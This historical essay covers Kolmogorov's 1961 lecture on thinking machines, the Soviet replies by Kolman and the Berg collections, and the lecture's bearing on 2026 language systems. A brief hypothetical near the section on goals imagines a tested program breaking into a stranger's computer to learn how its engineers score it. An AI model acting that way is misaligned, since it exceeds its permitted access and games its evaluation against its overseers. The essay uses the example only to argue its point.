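On 6 April 1961, Andrei Kolmogorov gave a lecture at Moscow State University called "Automata and Life". He had prepared it for staff and postgraduates of the faculty of mechanics and mathematics, but it became a public event. His colleague N. G. Rychkova wrote a popular account, which *Tekhnika – molodezhi* printed in October and November. *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kolman and Pekelis, 1968), a collection of arguments about thinking machines, opens with this account, followed directly by Kolman's reply. Kolmogorov thought the account correct in all essentials, though some of the wording was Rychkova's, and he prefaced it with five theses of his own.

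Borshchev and his co-authors had argued the year before that a dialectical materialist may believe in a conscious machine. Kolmogorov went further, counting himself among the "extremely desperate" cyberneticists (the Russian word can also mean reckless), who see no limit in principle to what cybernetics can explain about life, including human consciousness. People kept asking him whether machines could reproduce and evolve into better machines, whether they could be glad or sad or want something, and whether they could set themselves tasks that their builders had not set. Some tried to dismiss these questions by defining a machine as something that people make afresh each time, which rules out reproduction. Kolmogorov thought it unreasonable to avoid interesting problems by defining words narrowly.

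### Life and thinking defined by what a system does

Kolmogorov politely called Engels's definition of life progressive and correct for the time when people knew only the forms of life that had developed on Earth. In the age of space travel, he wrote, they might meet "forms of motion of matter" that had the important properties of living and even thinking beings but were built differently. He took that phrase from the article on life in the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, so he was asking for a broader definition in officially approved words.

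Kolmogorov's third thesis was that if we define being alive or being able to think in purely functional terms, we must accept that people could in principle create living and thinking beings. As an example of such a definition, he proposed counting as thinking any material system with which one can intelligently discuss the problems of modern science or literature. Given a functional definition, the conclusion follows if nothing prevents an artificial system from behaving in the required way. Kolmogorov spent most of the lecture defending this premise against objections based on logic, the smoothness of human movement and the size of the brain, and defended the definition itself much more briefly.

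Kolmogorov said that nobody had yet defined will, thought or emotion exactly, but that such definitions were possible at the level of rigour usual in natural science. Anyone who denied this, he said, was "unarmed" against solipsism, the view that a person can be sure of no mind but their own. We never observe other people's thoughts, but infer them from what people say and do. A critic who accepts behaviour as enough for people has to explain why it is not enough for a machine.

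The critic has a point, because my inference from my neighbour's behaviour to his thoughts relies partly on knowing that he has a brain like mine and grew up much as I did. Without that likeness, a machine's behaviour is still evidence of thought, but weaker evidence. The solipsism argument therefore shows that behaviour can count in favour of a mind, but not that thinking consists only of behaviour, as a purely functional definition would have it.

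Kolmogorov named three ways to study higher nervous activity: observing in detail what animals and people do, examining the structure of their brains, and what he called sympathetic understanding. He said that someone who knows nothing about conditioned reflexes can understand perfectly well what a cat or a dog wants by watching it attentively. This is somewhat harder with birds or fish, he said, but hardly impossible.

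He also described how little an observer without sympathy would understand. A stranger who watched human society as we watch an anthill might soon work out what railway timetables are for, because a person who loses one misses the train. But one evening a crowd gathers in a large hall, a few people climb on to a platform and make disordered movements while the rest sit quietly, and then everybody goes home. In another example, suggested by a young mathematician, people collect bottles of some liquid and then begin to wave their arms senselessly. The stranger could hardly tell whether the machinery had broken down or was pausing. Kolmogorov concluded that scientists must learn to describe objectively the mechanism that produces behaviour. He regarded this as a continuation of Pavlov's programme, which gave it a respectable precedent.

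Turing had asked whether one can build a machine that nobody could tell from a man. Kolmogorov found this question graceful, and simpler and shorter than his own, but thought it missed the point. He wanted to know whether people could create new life, as highly organised as ours and perhaps quite unlike it. Science fiction writers had begun to treat the subject. He called Lem's story "The Friend", about a machine that wants to govern humanity, interesting and witty, but found most novelists unimaginative. The Soviet writer Ivan Yefremov held that all perfect things resemble one another, so any higher being would have two eyes and a nose, perhaps slightly altered. Kolmogorov asked why a highly organised being should not look like a thin film of mould spread over rocks.

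Turing had conceded that a machine might think in its own way and still lose his game, but he set that case aside. Kolmogorov wanted to study it. His own example of a test, an intelligent conversation about science or literature, would not help, because a film of mould would do badly at it even if the mould could think. Such a conversation can be at most a sufficient sign of thought. Kolmogorov proposed a programme of research for the mould, but no test of whether it thinks.

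### Why incompleteness does not separate people from machines

Opponents had a mathematical argument against this. A formal system consists of fixed axioms and fixed rules for deriving new statements from them, and a machine can apply the rules. Since Kurt Gödel, logicians had known that in any consistent system rich enough to contain arithmetic, there are questions that seem meaningful and ought to have a definite answer, but that the rules can't answer. The opponents inferred that a machine could develop the system but that answering these questions took human thought.

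Kolmogorov replied that this argument uses an idealised notion of thinking, by which it is easy to prove that people cannot think either. The argument assumes that a person can answer every question correctly, including questions nobody has stated formally, and that the brain can carry out formal calculations of any length. He saw no reason to picture a human being as infinitely complex and holding infinitely many truths. To reach that condition, he joked, humanity would have to settle among the stars, organise its logical calculations throughout infinite space and pass them down by inheritance.

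The reply works because Gödel's result is about the gap between what a fixed formal system can prove and what is true, and does not involve people. Using it against machines requires the further premise that a person can always answer the questions the system cannot. A mathematician normally answers such a question by assuming something extra, for instance that the system contains no contradiction, and an engineer can give the machine the same assumption. The enlarged machine will then have a new question it cannot answer, but there is no guarantee that the mathematician can keep answering such questions forever, and wrongly assuming that a system is free of contradiction will lead to a wrong answer. None of this proves that the brain works like a formal system. Kolmogorov claimed only that the argument from Gödel's result gives no reason to stop asking whether people could create artificial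 beings with emotion, will and thought.

### Purposes that nobody set

In 1959 Kolmogorov wrote a preface to the Russian edition of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. In the preface, which Pospelov and Fet reprint, he still held, as he had in his encyclopaedia article, that machines only serve human purposes. He called their purposeful work a mere technical appendage to the purposeful activity of people. But he also credited Darwin with explaining scientifically how organisms came to have a purposeful structure without any mind to plan it. In 1961 he drew out what this implied for cybernetics.

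Many people defined cybernetics as the study of control systems and took having a goal to be the chief property of all such systems. Kolmogorov thought this held only if we picked out systems that resembled ourselves. He thought cybernetics also had to explain how such systems arise, and therefore how ordinary cause and effect, through natural development, lead to something we can regard as acting purposefully. (The English translation has "rationally", but the Russian word refers to fitness for a purpose.) He asked whether a crystal acts purposefully, since a seed crystal has no separate organs but grows in a suitable medium. He regarded it as an intermediate form and thought such forms were bound to exist.

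Kolmogorov's main example was heredity. People say that the purpose of the hereditary mechanism is to reproduce a species, passing on its properties while leaving room for variation and progress. "Who establishes this purpose?" he asked, and he could see no answer except the system itself. He added that these aims change during evolution.

An undated outline for a book or long article, found among Kolmogorov's papers and printed with the commentary on his letter to Berg that Pospelov and Fet published, arranges the same idea as a series of steps. The outline begins with the stability of a crystal lattice, then moves to things that persist while renewing their matter and energy, such as storms and whirlwinds. Growth, reproduction and organs of control come next. New kinds of system then appear through variation and selection, as in Darwin, through learning by trial, as in Pavlov, and through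 self-programming. The last entry is "artificial living beings". The storms are a problem for anyone who, like Andryushchenko, relied on Engels, because exchanging matter with the surroundings was supposed to distinguish a living body from a machine. A storm also lasts only through this exchange, but it is not alive.

Andryushchenko had also said that a machine has no aims or needs. Kolmogorov argued that living things once had none either, and that if blind selection gave them aims, machines that copied themselves with variations could acquire aims in the same way. No such machines existed in 1961, so he was describing only a possibility. He did not discuss the danger that no designer would have checked these aims, though Wiener had warned in 1960 that even purposes chosen deliberately might not be the ones people really want. Kolmogorov mentioned a machine that wishes to rule humanity,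 but only to praise the story about it.

### Can a machine that works in steps copy a skier?

The computers of the time were discrete devices, made of many elements that each had only a few possible states. They worked in cycles, and in each cycle an element's next state depended on the previous states of a fairly small number of others. Many people doubted that such a mechanism could reproduce what a human being does smoothly. Kolmogorov presented this objection sympathetically, with examples from sport. Athletes' movements, he said, are highly perfected, are guided wholly or partly by intuition, and seem to depend on a continuous geometrical sense. He told the mathematicians present that a slalom racer's path turns out to be an analytic curve, the smoothest kind of curve they deal with.

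Kolmogorov did not regard this as a fundamental difficulty, because he thought the brain most probably forms its intuition of a continuous line by discrete means. The noise in nerve signals supports his view. A smoothly varying signal in a nerve always carries some disturbance, so the next stage can distinguish only a limited number of levels. A discrete device with enough levels therefore loses nothing that the nerve could have used.

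Other critics argued that what happens in a given brain cell at a given moment often depends on chance, whereas an automaton follows its rules. The defenders of 1955 had themselves used the brain's partly random wiring to distinguish it from a computer. Kolmogorov answered that one can introduce randomness into automata too, though he warned that engineers often did it crudely, reusing one long tape of random numbers for different problems until the numbers were no longer random in any useful sense.

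Kolmogorov concluded that control in living organisms combines discrete and continuous mechanisms, as well as strict rules and probability. But he thought discrete mechanisms play the leading role in handling information, and he knew of no sound argument that they are more limited in principle than continuous ones.

### Small, medium and large numbers

The most common doubt was about the number of elements a machine would need to imitate the cortex, which alone contains billions of nerve cells. Kolmogorov first answered that conscious thought handles surprisingly little information. He said a slalom racer processes more information in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of intense thought. He inferred that a model of conscious life might need far fewer elements than a model of the whole brain.

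He then offered a classification of finite numbers, which he said was accurate only to an order of magnitude.

- A number is small if one can in practice go through every circuit of that many elements, or write out every logical function with that many inputs.
- It is medium if one cannot do this but can go through the elements themselves one by one.
- It is large if one cannot even go through the elements and can only devise a system of labels for them.

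Numbers too great even for labels he called super-large, and he said that he would not need them.

Kolmogorov illustrated small numbers with a lamp and three switches, each of which can point left or right. The switches have 2³ = 8 joint positions, and the wiring may leave the lamp on or off in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to wire it. Three is a small number because a patient person can write down all 256 wirings. Four switches have 16 positions and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 wirings. Five have 32 positions and 2³² = 4,294,967,296 wirings. Five is no longer small for a human being, because writing down one wiring every second without sleeping would take about 136 years.

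Kolmogorov illustrated a medium number with a hall of a thousand people. A guest would get a sore arm from shaking hands with all of them but could do it without missing anyone.

The table in Berg and colleagues gives typical values for a person and for a machine.

| Numbers | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 10 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| Large | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10 to the power 10¹⁰ |

The large numbers follow from the labels. A label of a hundred decimal digits can distinguish 10¹⁰⁰ things, and a person can easily write a hundred digits. A machine that can run through ten billion steps can write a label of ten billion digits. But Kolmogorov's small number for the machine, 10, is too high unless it is read within the order of magnitude he allowed himself. By the rule for switches, ten switches allow 2¹⁰²⁴ wirings, a number of 309 digits, which no machine could ever go through. Even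 six switches allow about 18 billion billion. Speed seems to help little with this sort of problem, since a machine millions of times faster than a person advances only from three switches to about five or six.

From this he concluded that some problems will remain beyond any machine, even at the highest possible level of technology and culture, and he pointed out that he had proved this without appealing to infinity. But he did not think this prevented anyone from modelling life or thought, because modelling a system does not require examining all its alternatives.

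Kolmogorov told cyberneticists to look first for problems that people can pose and solve without a huge search. His lamp example can illustrate such a problem. Suppose an electrician has to wire a stairwell lamp so that any of twenty switches turns it on or off. The possible wirings are too numerous to list, since their number has more than 300,000 digits, but a short rule describes the right one: the lamp changes whenever anyone moves a switch. The job takes roughly one component per switch.

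Young's figure of 15 billion brain cells, which Materialist had ridiculed, is a medium number in Kolmogorov's classification. As with the stairwell, a computer could run through the parts one by one but never through all the ways of connecting them. Anyone modelling the brain must therefore find the principles by which it works. Kolmogorov's argument answers the objection that the brain is too big, but it does not show that the brain has principles short enough for people to find. His only evidence that it might, at least for conscious thought, is his remark about the mathematician and the skier.

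The classification also gave Kolmogorov an answer to Marxist critics who thought that arithmetic could never produce anything new. His second thesis was that a system of very many elements, each acting purely "arithmetically", can acquire qualitatively new properties. He said that the analysis of life involves the dialectic of the large number and does not need the dialectic of the infinite. This is the law of quantity and quality, made more definite than it was in Engels by the use of numbers. For example, anyone can solve a certain problem with three switches by listing the cases, but no person can solve it that way with five.

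### Machines that compose music

Kolmogorov was much less confident about the machines of his own day. His fourth thesis was that cybernetics had achieved far less than popular books and articles claimed. Descriptions of "self-learning" automata, or of machines that composed music or wrote poems, were often based on an extremely simplified idea of creative work.

Kolmogorov explained how a typical composing program worked. It stored about seventy songs in numerical form. Given four opening notes, the machine found every place in the stored songs where those notes occurred in the same order, picked one at random and added the note that came next. It then repeated the search with the second to fifth notes. If it searched by seven notes, it would almost never find two songs that shared the same seven, so after playing seven notes of a song it would have to play that song to the end. If it searched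 by two, the choice would be so wide that listeners would hear a chaos of sounds. Some writers claimed in all seriousness that a machine primed with more notes would turn to serious music and one primed with fewer to modern jazz. Kolmogorov exempted the work of the Soviet researcher R. Kh. Zaripov from these complaints.

He said that nobody could yet state in objective terms how a being that wants music differs from one that does not. Until someone could, he argued, any machine that composed music would imitate only the outward features of the activity.

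Kolmogorov was equally impatient with colleagues who ignored existing knowledge in other sciences. At a meeting in the Moscow House of Writers, a speaker had announced a new kind of medicine, arguing that medical students should move to engineering colleges and mathematics faculties because the important processes in the body are cyclical and differential equations describe them exactly. Kolmogorov accepted that specialists in automatic control might help with particular problems if they first learned some medicine.

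Kolmogorov argued that cybernetics had so far studied only two extremes of the mind, conditioned reflexes and formal logical reasoning, and had done well with the second. Almost everything in between remained unstudied, including language and even something as simple as judging a movement accurately. Everybody recognises a grammatical sentence, but nobody could fully pass that knowledge on to a machine. He thought faultless machine translation might be possible only to and from Latin, because its rules are sufficiently complete and unambiguous.

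Kolmogorov suggested a project of his own in the same neglected area. A mathematician starts with a question and a vague hope about the answer, covers paper with half-formed sketches, and only later begins to reason formally. Machines could already help with the formulas. He wanted one that would help with the sketches, for instance by completing a rough drawing of a multidimensional figure, without taking the mathematician's place.

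### His criterion and the language systems of 2026

No computer in 1961 could discuss science or literature. In 2026 people do so every day with language systems, programs that learn to continue a given passage by training on enormous collections of text. They answer questions about a theorem or a novel in fluent prose. If Kolmogorov's example is read literally, anyone who accepts his definition has to say that these systems think. The word "intelligently" leaves some room for doubt, because the systems sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but a standard that excluded them for this reason would also exclude many people.

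A more serious doubt is whether such a system merely repeats stored answers. By Kolmogorov's numbers, an exchange of a thousand characters in an alphabet of thirty can take 30¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number of 1,478 digits. Only a tiny fraction of these make sense, but they are still far too many for any machine to store an answer to each. A system that replies sensibly to remarks nobody has made before must therefore be organised more economically. This makes the definition less shallow than it looks, although it does not specify which organisation would count as thought.

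Language systems also resemble the composing machine he mocked, because they usually produce text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on what came before. But the composing machine looked for exact matches in its store, so a longer context forced it to copy. A language system adjusts a single large set of numerical values to all its texts together, and can continue a sequence that occurs in none of them. His dilemma of copying or chaos therefore no longer applies, though the system may still reproduce some passages word for word.

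Kolmogorov's remark about wanting music still applies. A language system can talk well about a string quartet because people who wanted music have written about quartets. Even if that is enough for thinking, it does not settle whether the system wants anything, which was one of the lecture's opening questions. Sympathetic understanding works with a dog but is a poor guide here, because the system has learned from human writing how people describe their wishes. The system's structure is easier to examine than a brain's, because engineers can read every numerical value in it. In Kolmogorov's terms, they can go through the elements, but not through everything the elements do in combination.

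### The charge that such ideas degrade people

At the end of the lecture, Kolmogorov addressed people who found the subject repulsive. Some could not bear the thought that a human being is a material system of finite complexity, which science might one day "encode" and send by telegraph to another place. Others feared what analysis might show. For example, scientists studying the difference between beings who want music and beings who do not might find no reasonable ground for calling music nobler than other combinations of sounds.

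Kolmogorov thought that such feelings came from half-knowledge. He saw nothing degrading in wanting to understand ourselves completely, and expected a real understanding of our own capacities, supported by the whole of human culture, to arouse admiration. He thought people should replace their "silly and senseless fear" of being imitated by automata with satisfaction that human beings, who not long ago found simple arithmetic lofty and incomprehensible, can create such complicated things. The magazine's editors had headed this part "Materialism – it's wonderful!", and he approved. In his fifth thesis he wrote that no progress in understanding the mechanism of creative work could reduce the value and beauty of what people have created.

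This answers the complaint about dignity fairly well, since an explanation of how Pushkin's brain worked would not make his verse any worse. It does not address the fear of what an artificial being might do, and Kolmogorov did not separate the two concerns.

Kolmogorov's own side was also uneasy. Before the magazine account appeared, Aksel Berg, the head of the Academy's cybernetics council, sent him an inquiry about it. In his reply, published by Pospelov and Fet in 2001, Kolmogorov set out the five theses and wrote that he expected them to provoke great disputes. He did not blame Rychkova for the alarm, which he believed came from the content of his theses. He found nothing "criminal" in her account, even after the editors had somewhat vulgarised some details. He planned to defend the theses in a more serious publication, but needed time. Meanwhile, he had agreed with the magazine that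 the editors would heed Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, if Keldysh thought it wholly inadmissible to print a popular version first. The account came out, so Keldysh evidently did not stop it.

Kolmogorov added that his ideas were not at all new and that many people in the country shared them. It was prudent to say so after the campaign of the early 1950s, and Borshchev's paper from the previous year shows that it was also partly true.

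Kolmogorov sent a copy to Alexei Lyapunov, Berg's deputy on the council, with a note that he now doubted whether it had been wise to include his fourth thesis, about modest successes and exaggerated claims. He had written it for an internal discussion among cyberneticists, and he presumably worried about how it would look in a letter to Berg, who was responsible for promoting the field. The bolder thesis, about artificial living and thinking beings, did not trouble him in the same way.

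Berg was not persuaded. "Machines do not think and never will think," he wrote in 1962, adding that only the living nerve cells of the human brain can think. The collection *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics* opened with Kolmogorov's theses and closed with an article by Berg on putting cybernetics at the service of communism.

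## The replies to Kolmogorov, 1961–1968

Viktor Pekelis, the science editor of *Tekhnika – molodezhi*, wanted to open a discussion of cybernetics with an article by Kolmogorov. Rychkova, a junior researcher in Kolmogorov's department, described what followed in a memoir that Fet included in a 2014 reader on the history of computing. Kolmogorov refused to write up his lecture or edit the transcript, and finally gave the job to her. The editors thought her text too serious for the average reader, so they cut it into short pieces with jokey headings and had an artist add cartoons. Kolmogorov accepted this in return for space to state his theses himself. The magazine then put his name and portrait on her text without asking him. Kolmogorov refused the fee, and Vasily Zakharchenko of the magazine had to sign an order declaring Rychkova the author of Academician Kolmogorov's article and granting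 her the full payment of 500 roubles.

The literary critic Boris Byalik called his reply "Comrades, are you serious?", and the mathematician Sergei Sobolev answered with "Yes, quite serious". In 1955 Sobolev had put his name to the statement that machines would certainly never replace the human brain, so by the early 1960s he had moved some way towards Kolmogorov's view. Byalik's taunting title also raised the reasonable question of whether the cyberneticists meant "living" and "thinking" literally. Engineers could say that a machine's "memory" was a figure of speech, but Kolmogorov could not say the same of "thinking", because on his functional definition a machine that met the conditions would think in the full sense of the word.

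Arnošt Kolman wrote the most systematic reply, which Berg and colleagues printed in their 1968 collection under the heading "Machine cannot live, and mold cannot think!" The reply's title in English translation is "Once More on a Sense of Size", though the Russian phrase was presumably the usual one for a sense of proportion. Kolman had been among the first to defend cybernetics in 1955, and he still had no patience with conservatives who would not learn its methods. But he was equally annoyed by admirers who called Marx the first cyberneticist and the policy of the Communist parties an application of cybernetics.

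### Man as a machine

Kolman began, as Materialist had in 1953, with La Mettrie's comparison of man to a machine. He wrote that La Mettrie was right that nothing happens in the mind without a physiological process, and that no physiological process happens without a mechanical one. But he thought La Mettrie was wrong to conclude that mind is nothing but mechanism and that a man differs from lifeless matter only in being more complicated. Kolman answered with the official doctrine that an abrupt change separates living from lifeless matter and that the higher forms have their own laws. According to Pospelov, the authorities had locked Wiener's book away because of this doctrine.

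Kolmogorov could have agreed with all of this, since his second thesis claimed such a leap for systems of very many simple elements. To refute him, Kolman needed to explain why the leap to life or thought cannot happen in electronic circuits, and the comparison with La Mettrie does not explain this.

Kolman's account of cybernetics makes such a reason harder to find. He said that cybernetics studies control only from the quantitative side, but he counted order and structure as part of quantity. If the brain thinks because of how its parts are arranged, then thinking falls within cybernetics as he defined it. He therefore had to base the difference on something other than structure, and he chose the material and the history.

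### Evolution and labour

Kolman argued that people who say man is a machine overlook how each came about. Natural evolution produced human beings out of organic cells, over a period far longer than the history of technology, whereas human labour in society produces machines out of electron tubes and transistors. He concluded that it was wrong to blur the difference between the natural and the artificial.

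Kolman's facts are right, but his conclusion also assumes that a thing's origin limits what it can be. The synthesis of urea, which Engels had welcomed, showed that this is false of substances. Wheat is also a problem for Kolman. It is alive, but it is partly a product of labour because farmers have bred it for thousands of years. It shows that a living thing can also be a product of labour, though not that labour can turn lifeless matter into life, because the farmers began with a living grass.

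The historical argument is more persuasive about abilities that can only come from past experience. People learn what a promise is by living among others who keep or break their promises, and a new machine has no such experience. But a newborn child has none either, and within about twenty years it acquires much of what humanity took millennia to work out. A machine that could learn would also acquire a history of its own, though a different one from ours.

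### Dogs, chairs and definitions

Kolman agreed with Kolmogorov that nobody should win the argument by defining a machine too narrowly. He wrote that only narrow-minded enemies of cybernetics did that, or vitalists, who explain life by special forces. But he thought stretching a definition was no better. That way one can prove that dogs do not differ from chairs, because both have four legs, or workers from capitalists, because both are "producers". He accused some Anglo-American sociologists of abolishing the class struggle in this way. One could even, he argued, call the universe a clock and then ask who the watchmaker was.

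These examples show that things which share one feature may differ in every way that matters. They would refute Kolmogorov if he had chosen a feature as trivial as having four legs, but he proposed the ability to discuss modern science or literature intelligently, which requires remembering, drawing inferences and following what the other person means. Kolman needed to name something essential to thinking that a being could lack and still hold such a conversation.

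Kolman conceded that chemical structure cannot define life and proposed a list of functions instead: taking in matter and breaking it down, growth, self-reproduction and, above all, self-regulation of the exchange of matter and energy with the surroundings. He thought it quite possible that engineers would soon build devices that "model" these functions, but he denied that the devices would be alive.

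Kolman's denial makes sense only if modelling a function differs from performing it. A computer model of digestion does not digest anything, but a computer model of addition really adds. If thinking is like addition in this respect, a good enough model of thinking thinks, and Kolmogorov is right. Kolman would be right if thinking were like digestion, but he gave no reason to believe it is. His case is weaker still for a device that took in matter, grew and copied itself, because it would be performing the functions on his list.

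Kolman also rejected the complaint that exact definitions of thought, emotion and will were missing. Philosophers and psychologists, he wrote, had long defined thought, for instance as an indirect, abstract and generalised reflection of objective reality, or as a higher product of the brain. The second definition rules out thinking machines from the start, which makes it as narrow as the definitions of "machine" he had just condemned. The first does not mention the brain, and a machine that formed general concepts from what it observed might meet it. Kolman asked scientists to revise definitions only in the light of established facts, not of their own wishes. This rule is usually sound, but here people needed a definition to know which facts would show that a machine was thinking.

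Kolman then imagined that the cyberneticists would replace their transistors with protein and living cells and grow a living brain in the laboratory. He replied that such a device would differ fundamentally from a computer because it would work on a living basis. Kolman thus avoided calling such a brain a machine, but he conceded most of the rest of the argument. Kolmogorov had asked whether people could create living and thinking beings, and he cared little what they were called.

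### Could the mould think?

Despite the heading over his article, Kolman allowed that creatures unlike us could have minds, a position close to Kolmogorov's first thesis. He wrote that highly organised beings might have silicon where we have carbon, or fluorine where we have oxygen, and that they might be liquid or consist of particles and fields. They would transform their surroundings and create their own technology, and this labour would raise their capacity to reflect the world to a very high level.

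Kolman doubted that people could ever know such minds. He recalled that the French astronomer Laplace had suggested laying out the theorem of Pythagoras in bright lights on the plains of Siberia to show Martians that thinking beings lived on Earth. Kolman replied that beings in a watery world in the Andromeda nebula would have no geometry of measurement, nor even arithmetic in our sense, so mathematical signals would mean nothing to them. He argued that researchers had made progress with Maya writing by computer only because they shared concepts with the Maya, which came from a common environment.

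The example of the watery world goes too far, since creatures living in water could still count one another. The remark about a common environment is better, but it supports Kolmogorov's case for machines. People would build an artificial being on Earth and could give it human language and human problems from the start, so it would share far more with them than any inhabitant of Andromeda would.

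Kolman also accused his opponents of panpsychism, the doctrine that all matter has a mind. He said that attributing thoughts and feelings like ours to beings wholly unlike us was no better founded than believing that opposite electric charges love each other and like charges hate each other. The comparison is unfair to Kolmogorov, who had imagined a highly organised being that only looked like mould, not ordinary mould with a mind. He proposed to learn about its inner state from its behaviour, whereas an electric charge does nothing that an inner state is needed to explain.

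### Whose goals does a machine have?

Kolman held that every goal a machine pursues comes from the people who designed it. Against Kolmogorov, he quoted Kolmogorov's own encyclopaedia article of 1958, which ended by saying that machines only carry out auxiliary operations for purposes set by man. Kolman thought this was still true and that no facts contradicted it. Some programs already worked out part of their own instructions or proposed scientific hypotheses, but only because somebody had programmed them to. Even a machine that reproduced and improved itself would owe these abilities to its designer.

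Kolmogorov had addressed this argument in the lecture when he asked who sets the purpose of heredity. Evolution gave people hunger and fear, yet nobody concludes that a person's hunger belongs to evolution. Kolman could reply that evolution is not a designer and has no purposes to pass on. But parents and teachers do have purposes and deliberately shape a child's character, and the child may still grow up to want things the adults never wanted.

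Kolman's claim can also be read in two ways. It may mean only that whatever a machine does can be traced back to something its designers did. No invention could refute this, because whatever the machine came to pursue, he could say that its designer had made it capable of doing so. The more substantial reading is that a machine will pursue only what its designers had in mind. That would reassure people who feared machines, but it does not follow from machines having designers.

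A story in Kolman's own article shows the difference. He quoted a lecture in which Wiener told the legend of Rabbi Loew of Prague, who made a clay servant, the golem, to chop wood and carry water. The rabbi brought it to life by putting a note with the name of God in its mouth. One day he forgot to remove the note when he went out, and the golem, still doing the two jobs he had made it for, chopped up his furniture and flooded his rooms.

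Wiener had also warned that complex machines need educated people to look after them, and that educated people are unwilling to submit to someone else's will. Kolman replied that Wiener was no Marxist and did not see that people would revolt against automation only under capitalism. In a communist society, he wrote, a person consciously accepts the discipline of the collective. This may or may not answer the point about workers, but public ownership would not have prevented the damage in the story of the rabbi.

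The same thing could happen with a computer program. Suppose engineers test a program by having it break into practice computers, and it breaks into a stranger's computer to find out how the engineers are scoring it. Kolman could trace the program's interest in the score to the engineers, but they would not have chosen the break-in.

### What nobody can write down

Kolman's last main argument was that a huge part of what the brain does cannot be described formally, so people cannot transfer it to machines. He granted that a machine can carry out whatever people can describe exactly, including, in his view, conditioned reflexes and the formal operations of logic, and he thought this a considerable achievement. But he concluded that no automaton could pass for a human being or even an animal.

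He then conceded that one could legitimately suppose this limitation was temporary and that scientists would some day describe sensation, emotion, will, temperament and character formally. In that case, he wrote, there would be "no fundamental obstacles" to reproducing them in cybernetic devices. He could hardly imagine how anyone would set about it. He asked only that people call the supposition a hypothesis, and one far from reality.

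Kolmogorov could have accepted these terms. He had claimed only that artificial thinking beings are possible in principle, and he had complained about exaggerated reports of machines that composed music. Kolman's concession is also hard to reconcile with a statement on the same page that automata will "always" be mere derivatives of man, performing physical actions that only human beings can interpret in ideas. Materialists hold that the brain also works by physical processes, so they need an argument for why such processes can amount to understanding in a brain but never in a machine.

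Kolman's main argument also has a gap, because it assumes that people must describe an ability before a machine can have it. The 1955 paper by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov had already discussed machines whose responses change with experience, and such a machine may learn from examples something its builders cannot put into words. Kolmogorov's example of such knowledge was grammar, and the language systems of 2026 write grammatical sentences after training on text, although no one gave them a complete set of rules.

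Kolman was much more willing to accept that computers could help plan society than that they might think. He wanted a cybernetic model of a communist society with no idle or overloaded parts, in which information would flow as freely from the "peripheral organs" to the "brain" as in the other direction. He believed planners could use such a model to work out the best course of development for the whole country.

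### The editors' position in 1963 and 1968

Kolman and Aksel Berg edited *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics* (1963) and, with Pekelis, the 1968 collection. They gave Kolmogorov first place but did not share his conclusions. Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, cites the opening of the 1963 book for the view that people create computers and that computers work strictly by the rules of mathematics and logic. Kolmogorov could have said much the same of the parts of the brain, which each obey the laws of physics, but that does not show what the whole brain can do.

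Kirtchik finds two arguments against thinking machines repeated in many Soviet texts. The first is that computers only reproduce existing patterns and never create anything new, and the second is that human thinking comes from society, not from the chemistry of the brain. She notes that both orthodox philosophers and cybernetics enthusiasts used these arguments. Among the enthusiasts, Berg and Kolman certainly did.

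In their foreword to the 1968 collection, Berg and his colleagues recalled that in 1955 the French physiologist Kossa had declared machines incapable of learning, of passing from the concrete to the abstract or of criticising anything, and that most of these assertions had already collapsed. This made them wary of new prohibitions on one point, whether machines could ever think. Berg had written in 1962 that they never would, but in the foreword he and his colleagues wrote that for the present nobody could prove that an artificial thinking being was possible, or say how to make one.

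The editors backed this up with Marx's remark that mankind sets itself only problems it can solve, because a problem arises only when the conditions for solving it exist or are forming. They took the remark as a reason to put the question aside. But Kolmogorov had already raised it, and thousands of magazine readers had followed him, so by Marx's principle the conditions for an answer should have been forming.

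The editors repeated Kolman's position on goals and extended it to harder cases. A machine might write its own program, find a shorter method than the one it started with, refuse a badly stated problem or even build improved versions of itself, but it would still be acting for a purpose that people had put into it. According to the foreword, if scientists ever grew artificial organisms with some mental life, there would hardly be any reason to call them machines. Together, these two rules exclude by definition any machine with a purpose of its own.

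The collection also contains an argument from physics by the biologist K. Trincher. He wrote that any machine wears out as it works, including the parts that store its program. It can take materials from its surroundings, but not a new program. Living things as a whole, in a stable environment, maintain their structure and even grow more complex. Trincher concluded that no material model can fully reproduce life.

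Trincher's comparison is uneven because it sets a single machine against a community of organisms. A single animal also wears out and dies. A fair comparison would use a population of machines that repaired and copied one another, with faulty copies dropping out. The second law of thermodynamics permits such a population as long as it receives energy from outside. None existed in 1968, so Trincher was right about the machines of that time.

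The foreword's most distinctive claim is that it makes no sense to speak of intelligence outside society. The editors argued that consciousness draws on two equally important sources of information, nature and dealings with other people. In their view, working together gives rise to thought, and the need to exchange information gives rise to language. They considered an intelligent being without a collective as meaningless as a single living thing in a boundless lifeless world.

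Soviet psychology supported part of this. Lev Vygotsky's theory that a child's mental development is essentially a social process was still dominant in the 1960s. But people who learn to think among others remain intelligent when they are alone. Refusing to call a solitary being on another planet intelligent settles Kolmogorov's question by definition.

The social argument is also weaker against machines than the editors supposed, because it applies only to a machine outside human society. Kolmogorov's example was a system that could discuss science and literature with people, so it would already be taking part in the exchange that, according to the foreword, produces thought. To exclude it, a critic has to explain why exchanging words with people is not enough to make something a member of society. Evald Ilyenkov tried to do this in a stronger version of the argument from 1966 onwards.

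## Soviet fiction about thinking and runaway machines, 1958–1968

The arguments over Kolmogorov's lecture also appeared in short stories. The physicist Anatoly Mickevich wrote several of the best under the pen name Anatoly Dneprov. For a time he headed a department at *Tekhnika – molodezhi*, the magazine that printed the lecture. According to the biographical note published with the English text of his *The Game* (1961), he worked in military intelligence from 1943, left the military in 1956 and began his literary career in 1958.

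### The stadium that translated Portuguese

"The Game" appeared in the popular science magazine *Znanie – sila* (Knowledge Is Power) about a month after Kolmogorov spoke and several months before his lecture was published, so Dneprov was probably not responding to the lecture. In the story, Professor Zarubin invites the 1,400 delegates to a congress of young mathematicians to play a "purely mathematical game" at the Lenin Stadium. Each delegate gets a number and a place on the field. Zarubin gives binary numbers to a man at the northern stand, who passes them right, left or back, depending on how they begin. The others add their own number to the one they hear, or follow some other simple rule, and tell a neighbour the result. The narrator keeps only the first four digits, so when he hears 111010 he says 1110 to the girl in front of him.

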